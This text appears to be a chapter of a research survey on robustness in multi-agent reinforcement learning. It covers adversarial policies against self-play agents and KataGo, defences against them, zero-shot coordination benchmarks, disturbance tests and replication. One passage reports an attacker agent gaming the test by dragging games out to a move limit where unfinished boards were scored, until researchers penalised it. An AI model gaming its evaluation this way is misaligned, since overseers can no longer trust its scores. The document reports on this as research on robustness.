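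Self-play removes many weaknesses, because an agent that discovers one will use it against its copy until the copy learns to defend against it. The weaknesses that remain tend to be those that rarely come up when the agent plays itself.

### Simulated robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against the simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, compared with 680 to 1,360 million for the original agents. The attackers earned a reward only for winning and could observe the victim's actions but not its network.

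In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary trained blocker won 47% of games against this runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but won 99% of games against the adversary. Since nothing else about the two players had changed, this is strong evidence that the adversary had won through what the runner observed.

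Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won this game less than 1% of the time, so the adversary must have learned particular positions that disrupted the runner. In a penalty shootout, however, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games, which suggests that the victims in that game were already fragile.

The results in sumo were mixed. An agent that falls over loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling attacker. The attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a relevant rule, making it a loss instead of a draw when a player fell before its opponent had touched it.

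The attack mostly failed against the four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes (24 numbers for a humanoid's joints, 15 for an ant's). But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. The blocker result comes from a single trained runner, so it shows that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

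Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers. A runner trained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, although they had to physically trip the runner.

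### A weak player that beats KataGo

The humanoids were clumsy by human standards, so their failures might have come from poor play in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and they capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

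Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an attacker against it from random initial weights. During its own search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions, and finally against the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it did so by exploiting little more than a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

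They repeated the training against this patched version, and the second attacker exploited a much deeper flaw by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo playing at 4,096 visits. If perfect play makes the game even, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.95 on a scale with a maximum of 1. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

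The attacker plays Go badly. Amateurs can beat it, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur who plays normally, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Other programs had similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who independently trained an attacker against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The ring attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. Those figures probably understate the weakness, since the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

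### Would a real opponent ever do this?

One objection is that these attackers are unrealistic. They play an enormous number of games against a KataGo that never adapts, and they can query its network at will. Their 97% win rate does not predict how KataGo will do against the people it normally plays.

KataGo's history partly supports the objection. After the program appeared in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a sparring partner and for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

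Once the attack was known, however, people could carry it out without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the attacker's game records. On a public server, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other players then used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, also reported success.

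This reply convinces me on one point about Go, which is that using the weakness took no computing, even though finding it took a great deal.

The attack also requires no access to the target program, because someone can learn it on open-source software and then use it against a closed program, as the wins against FineArt illustrate. The reply does not apply to the simulated humanoids, since no person has reproduced those attacks.

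### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether Go programs can be made safe from such attacks. They wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunder a human could easily avoid, and that no attacker can reliably beat with little training. They point out that anyone who matches the program's own training can produce an equally good copy and win half of all games, so an attack is interesting only if it takes much less training than that.

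KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) from positions in which a ring attack was under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

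Their January 2025 version reports these win rates, with the attacker always searching 600 visits per move:

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| | | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
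| | | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| | New ring attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

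All three defences failed against newly trained attackers, but the first two worked well against attackers that KataGo had already faced, so a defender who tested only against those would have concluded that the problem was solved. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, and it won 75% of games. The 9% in the table includes all the earlier training that this attacker built on.

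The nine rounds made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, though still superhuman. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days in total and training the attackers took 5,114, so a way to find attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds.

The vision transformer result is harder to interpret. Training the attacker took more than four times as much compute in total as training the program, which is not a small amount by the yardstick above. The program was also weaker than KataGo, at about the level of top professionals. But the original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a human expert could repeat the retrained attack. The convolutional network is therefore not the sole cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

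### What more search can and cannot fix

More search made every attack less successful, but by very different amounts. Against the undefended KataGo, raising the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits cut the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. That much search takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72% figure comes from 50 games, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. After the nine rounds, an eightfold increase in search cut the new ring attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%.

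Some attackers trained only against opponents using at most 512 visits and still won at 65,536, while others did not. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which would succeed. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. This attacker's 4% win rate may therefore mean that the defended program is hard to beat at that setting, or only that the attacker stopped learning too early.

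The attackers could win while searching less than their victims. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of three attackers and kept the defended programs at 512 visits. The attackers still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits and 13% to 29% with no search.

Attackers can exploit both the opponent and the test itself. During training, the gift attacker began dragging games out to a 900-move limit, where the software would score the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The attacker stopped only after the researchers penalised reaching the limit more than the heaviest possible defeat.

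### Why the weakness survives

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defences. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and they vary enormously in size, the state of the group inside and much else. KataGo learns ordinary fights between large groups well because self-play is full of them, but little of that knowledge carries over to rings. Each attacker finds one or two of the many gaps and has no incentive to find more. This fits the nine rounds, in which the attackers kept producing new versions of the ring that look much the same to a human.

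The gift attack, which has a different cause, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The same shape is harmless in most games because the rule almost never matters. KataGo's developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

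Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the average success rate of the ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91% with this design. But the paper tested the existing attack, against which the earlier defences had also seemed to work, and left other adversarial strategies to future work. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league with its exploiters, may be more robust than plain self-play, but they did not test this.

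### Finding bad situations for a team

Teammates with a shared reward have no opponent to exploit them, but they can still fail in situations that ordinary testing rarely reaches. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for many different settings in which a multi-agent policy does badly. It trains no attacker, so it needs much less compute than the method used against KataGo, and it works with any type of agent.

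DisQ, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced, uses the agents' own predictions to decide which situations are worth testing. It applies to agents trained with Q-learning, which estimate the return they can expect from each available action. Let $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ be agent $i$'s estimate for its best action in starting state $s$. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big|Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)\big|.$$

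If one agent expects a return of 100 and its only teammate expects 20, then $D(s) = 80$. Both will receive the same reward, so at least one of them must be wrong about how the episode will go. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Run 25 episodes and set a threshold that $D$ exceeds in about 10% of their starting states.
2. Generate a new starting state and compute $D$, which requires no simulation.
3. Run the episode if $D$ is above the threshold, and otherwise discard it.

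Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with two ways of generating starting states. One picks them at random, and the other, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly recombines and alters those that led to the lowest returns. They counted an episode as a failure if its return was among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing. The table shows the share of executed episodes that failed:

| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
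|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent tells another where to go, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover two landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In the first task, DisQ roughly doubled the failure rate with either generator. The genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. Needing fewer episodes matters when each one takes a lot of computing to simulate. In the third task, though, results were worse with DisQ than without it, and in the fourth it made almost no difference.

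In the zombie game, the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in return, so no test that looks only at the start can help much. Even when the start matters, disagreement often comes later. With two agents, two landmarks and separate networks, 22% of failures had a large disagreement at the start, 60% developed one only during the episode, and 18% never had one. DisQ also depends on reasonably accurate estimates. With one half-trained shared network, it selected failures at about half the rate of random testing.

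One weakness of the premise that teammates should agree is that agents often see different things, so two agents can have different expectations even if neither has learned badly. In the first task, for example, only the speaker knows the goal. Low returns are also an imperfect sign of poor coordination. With separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failed landmark episodes but also in 21.7% of the others.

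Gross and colleagues also propose that the gap between agents' estimates explains why an episode failed, but one of their two examples suggests otherwise. Two agents with a shared network both estimated a return of about −40, while the actual return was −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79, but both were too high by about 43. Comparing the estimates cannot reveal an error that they share.

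## Unfamiliar partners and changed conditions

The teammates in the previous section had at least trained together. In practice, an agent may have to work with people or with agents that somebody else trained, in places it has never seen and with equipment that misbehaves. It can fail in three different ways:

| Failure | What changes | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| With a new partner | The teammate's policy | Pair the agent with people or with agents from other training runs |
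| In a new environment | The map, level or task | Run the agent on layouts that it never trained on |
| Under disturbance | Observations, actions or physics go wrong while the team is working | Add noise or interference and measure the return |

### Left or right

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they get past and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. Researchers train ten pairs from scratch, and five pairs happen to learn to keep left and five to keep right. Every agent scores 1 with its training partner, so the training scores don't show that the pairs learned different conventions.

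Pairing the first agent from one run with the second agent from a different run gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairings. Both agents keep left in 5 × 4 = 20 of them and both keep right in another 20, so the average score is 40/90, or about 0.44.

Researchers call this test cross-play. For $n$ runs of a two-player game, the cross-play score is

$$\mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2),$$

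where $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ is the return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The average can hide a lot. No pairing in the corridor actually scores 0.44, since each scores either 1 or 0. If nine of the ten runs had learned left, cross-play would rise to 72/90 = 0.8, but the remaining agent would still collide with everybody from the other runs.

The goal of zero-shot coordination is for agents to cooperate well with partners they never met in training, without further learning. Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, does not aim at this, because the copies can rely on whatever habits they share.

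Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the problem is worse in cooperation than in competition. In their zero-sum example, an agent plans for the best possible opponent and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it expects its partner to help it reach a reward of 8, and gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. People have played successfully alongside OpenAI Five, but Carroll and colleagues note that this may reflect the agents' individual skill rather than coordination.

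### Hanabi and Other-Play

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

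Agents that learn together invent meanings for their actions that unfamiliar partners can't guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a remedy and illustrated it with a game in which two agents that have not trained together each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and give a reward of 1.0, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. If both chose the tenth lever because it stands out, they would receive 0.9 every time.

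Other-Play leads agents to this choice by training each one with a copy of itself whose view of the game has been relabelled at random. It looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours. An agent then can't learn that a red hint means "play your newest card", because its partner may see red as blue.

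Other-Play would not solve the corridor problem, because the relabelling swaps left and right, so the partner agrees with the agent half the time whatever the agent does. The method works only if there is a good strategy that does not depend on the labels. Researchers also have to specify which relabellings are harmless.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs and three seeds, and played 10,000 games with every pairing. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

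| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are nearly identical in all four rows, so they can't be used to judge how well the agents work with unfamiliar partners. The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play did, although the task was not designed to prevent private conventions. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

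Agents can also get around the relabelling. One Other-Play agent treated a hint of any colour as an instruction to play the fifth card, a convention that shuffling the colours does not change. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play in three-player Hanabi, but 17.36 when all three came from different training runs.

### Do these agents work with people?

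Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with the best available self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

This is good evidence that one agent was a better partner than the other, but not that Other-Play was the reason, because Hu and colleagues did not compare agents that differed only in whether they were trained with Other-Play. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so a high cross-play score did not guarantee good results with people.

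More recent results show an even larger gap. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired agents trained with four learning methods with a program that follows conventions popular among human players. The method with the best cross-play score, 24.43, scored only 4.41 with this program. They counted a game as zero if the team lost all its lives, which lowers such averages. Separate runs of one method can converge on a style of play that no person uses.

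Another possible problem with cross-play is that all the agents usually come from the same code, while independent developers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They created 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and starting weights, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Shared code therefore doesn't seem to inflate cross-play scores much, at least for Other-Play in Yokai, the one card game they tested. But one team wrote all the versions, and every version used the same basic learning algorithm.

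The score may also not reflect what people want from a partner. In a 2021 experiment, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, and with a learned Other-Play agent. Scores were similar, but people preferred SmartBot.

A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), shows that people do not always prefer hand-written rules to learned behaviour. In the study, 241 people each played four games with each of two bots from a pool of eight. This time SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received comparable teamwork ratings. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions by limiting what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves, were among the highest rated.

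The team's score correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the bot (r = 0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random). Without the random bot, the ability to play with many different kinds of AI had no significant correlation with the ratings. The number of participants makes correlations with this ability look more certain than they are, because a bot's scores with other AIs are the same for everyone who rates it, which leaves at most eight different bots to compare.

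Obvious mistakes seem to matter a great deal. Participants could press a button when they found a move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the bot played a card, the information available to the bot was enough to show that the card was unplayable.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built a research version of the video game Overcooked, with five kitchen layouts, to test whether agents need to learn about people in order to work with them. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for a shared reward of 20.

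The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained one kind of agent with this network as its partner, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents. Each of the sixty participants played all five layouts with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network scored higher than the others on three layouts and about as high as the best of them on the other two.

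The self-play agents were rigid. In one layout they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that varied artificial partners could replace the human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works in two stages:

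1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one before training, halfway to its final reward and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to work with all of them.

Partners from different training runs follow different conventions, and the early versions are still bad at the game. In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent, and people also preferred it as a partner.

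The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. Strouse and colleagues repeated the training with only the finished versions and measured the average number of deliveries with various partners:

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| An untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding different network designs to the full set of partners brought no improvement, which supports the explanation that the agent benefited from partners of different skill. The study is weaker evidence that human data are unnecessary, because the rival agent learned from a model that imitated human players using half of only five recorded games per layout.

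Training with varied partners does not help an agent much if all of them pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who wants to cook only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the game's reward, so it had no experience with partners who had other preferences.

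### Was Overcooked testing coordination?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. An imitation of a person behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees more situations. The agent may have needed only this variety, not a partner that resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population had not helped.

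In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found considerable support for this explanation. They illustrate it with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb's number. He could succeed with any partner by checking whether the number is odd or even. But a Bob who trained with one Alice has seen only the bulbs for her favourite button, so he fails when a new Alice presses another. Because the game requires no shared convention, his failure comes from seeing too few bulbs in training.

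To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout and had them play each other. They saved every tenth state from these games and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention.

| Layout | Self-play / cross-play, standard training | Self-play / cross-play, with added starting states |
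|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In two of the five layouts, agents already coordinated well with partners they hadn't trained with. In Forced Coordination, the added states nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. In the other two layouts, cross-play scores more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. That is fair for the benchmark as a whole but goes a little too far for the last two layouts, where some of the remaining gap may come from incompatible conventions.

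The added states also came from games with the same agents later used as test partners. The experiment therefore identifies the cause of the failures but does not provide a method for working with unfamiliar partners. It also included no people, so it cannot establish why Carroll and colleagues' agent worked better with them.

Gessler and colleagues designed layouts in which wide experience is not enough. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only their immediate surroundings, the recipe varies, and often only one cook can see it. In the "test-time" layouts, the cooks must work out a signal for each recipe while they play, using feedback on whether a delivery was correct. Wrong deliveries reduce the score. On the simpler of these layouts, self-play agents scored 145 with themselves and −81 in cross-play. Other-Play scored −3 in cross-play, and Fictitious Co-Play scored 6.

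In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported high cross-play scores on all six new layouts without using a new learning algorithm, which the earlier results had seemed to call for in 2025. In each session, they gave a language model the rules and two hours to write a program that plays the game, test the program against a copy of itself and revise it. They told the model to aim for a program that cooperates well with independently written ones. The finished program played without further help from the model. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions.

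| Method | Cross-play, simple test-time layout | Cross-play, wide test-time layout |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −81 | −30 |
| Other-Play | −3 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 6 | 23 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 155 | 177 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 172 | 218 |

Programs by different language models also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models simply remembered the benchmark. Both Claude models could name all six layouts and GPT-6 Astra could name none, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The programs also remained compatible on two new layouts.

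The models still share much background knowledge from the text they learned from, and this may lead them to the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on shared understanding when they work with strangers. That is reasonable if the goal is to cooperate with people. But the models did not learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that agents trained that way can now solve the problem.

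In Hanabi, the programs scored lower than learned agents in cross-play but much higher when paired with the program that follows human conventions. Fable's programs scored 14.87 with that partner, and 20.25 when the model had a written description of the conventions. Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as one of the written programs. The best network scored 24.14 in cross-play and 21.97 with the convention-following program. Nobody has yet tested these agents with people.

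### Training in many environments

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so their results do not show how an agent would perform in a kitchen it had not trained in. They suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating.

In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues tried this, calling it cross-environment cooperation. They wrote generators that can produce billions of solvable coordination tasks, including Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents on many of these tasks with a single partner. The agents worked better with people on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained by competing methods, which suggests that varying the environment can partly replace varying the partner. The result also fits Gessler and colleagues' finding, since an agent that has seen many kitchens is less easily disrupted by a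 partner who leaves a plate in an odd place. However, the agents' generality is still fairly narrow, because the new kitchens share the rules and objects of the old ones.

### Melting Pot

Cross-play assumes that both agents have the same goal. DeepMind's Melting Pot, first released in 2021, extends testing with unfamiliar partners to games where interests may conflict. In one of its games, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others.

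Developers train a group of agents in a game. Evaluators then place some of these agents among background players, which the evaluators trained separately and which no longer learn. The developers' agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The score is the average return of the developers' agents alone.

This method tests more than willingness to cooperate. Agents that always clean the river would do well among themselves but badly among players who never clean. Because the background players' returns do not count towards the score, agents can also score well by leaving the cleaning to cooperative background players. Agents with high scores do well for themselves among unfamiliar players, but those players may not benefit.

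A 2023 contest based on Melting Pot attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Several entries beat the organisers' baseline agents, so the established methods were not the best available. The organisers also concluded from the entries that the way cooperative ability is evaluated needed to improve. The contest tested agents with new co-players in familiar games, so it provides little evidence about new environments.

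### Noise, interference and recovery

A team can also fail with its usual partners in its usual environment if something goes wrong. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied such disturbances on 18 simulated tasks. The tasks involve robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. The researchers trained teams without disturbances and then measured three things:

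- cooperation, the return under normal conditions;
- robustness, the return while a disturbance is going on;
- resilience, the return after the disturbance has stopped, starting from the state it left behind.

A team may recover from almost any starting state but fail whenever its sensors are noisy, or it may cope with noisy sensors but fail to recover from some starting states.

Li and colleagues used 13 disturbances. Six affected what the agents observed, and six affected their actions. Both groups included interference that was random, chosen to do the greatest immediate harm, or produced by an attacker that had learned to do harm. It affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. For the thirteenth disturbance, the researchers changed physical properties such as mass and counted the worst result from 50 trials.

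The 82,620 experiments that Li and colleagues report are evaluations, not separate training runs. The total is the product of 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 configurations and 27 measurements (one of cooperation and 13 each of robustness and resilience), which implies 3,060 trained teams, each measured 27 times. The study is still very large, but its evidence about a method's reliability on any one task comes from five seeds per configuration.

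Cooperation predicted robustness fairly well when disturbances were mild: teams that did better under normal conditions usually also did better with a little noise. The link weakened as disturbances did more damage, so a team's normal score is least informative about the most damaging ones. Across disturbances, the amount of damage correlated strongly with how much the link weakened (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience).

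Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could fail with disturbed observations, and teams that coped with slight disturbance to every agent could fail when a single agent was disturbed more heavily. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, but this explanation remains uncertain because the effect of increasing the noise depended on the task.

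The researchers also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or network size. On half of the tasks, these settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Letting the critic learn faster than the policy generally helped. Some popular techniques often hurt performance, including having all agents share one network, although sharing could still help when the agents were identical.

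With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings for their high combined score on the same three measures. The benefit they report for early stopping has a similar problem. They saved whichever version of a team had the best combined score during training, so by that measure it could not be worse than the final version.

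A further test makes it less likely that the gains came only from this selection. Li and colleagues applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness that had not been used to choose them. Cooperation improved by 89.43% over the default settings, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. Researchers who compare a new robust method with a poorly tuned older one could therefore easily mistake the effect of better settings for that of a better method.

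## Re-running and rebuilding published systems

In Li and colleagues' robustness tests, better training settings alone raised cooperation by more than half. Any published score may depend on choices like these, and the obvious check is for somebody to produce the result again. Researchers use the word "replication" for several different checks:

- Re-running the original code, usually with a new seed. This can reveal whether the first run was lucky, but it repeats any bug in the code.
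- Rebuilding the system from its published description. This also tests whether the description is complete, and it leaves behind bugs that only the original code had.
- Testing the same claim in a new setting, for example with different rules or bodies. A success suggests that the claim is general, but a failure may be due to the new setting.

Only re-running and rebuilding can reproduce a result in the strict sense.

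### OpenAI's second run

OpenAI Five was trained in a single run that lasted ten months. During that time, the developers kept changing the network, the observations and the training process, and the game received updates. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so they used a technique they called surgery. They altered the network so that, where possible, it still chose every action with the same probability as before, and then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, so nobody could repeat the run exactly.

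After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code, settings and game version. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it. They say the training took two months, but the dates they list, May 18 and June 12, 2019, are less than four weeks apart.

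Rerun is good evidence that the finished training method works from a fresh start, and that OpenAI Five's strength did not depend on a lucky series of changes. The changes seem to have held OpenAI Five back, since it levelled off at a lower level than Rerun reached. But Rerun is only one more run by the same team, on a training system that outsiders did not have. The 20% also excludes the resources used to develop the method, and Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run. The 98% is a score against one opponent, and such scores can be a poor guide to how a policy performs against others.

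### AlphaStar on a smaller budget

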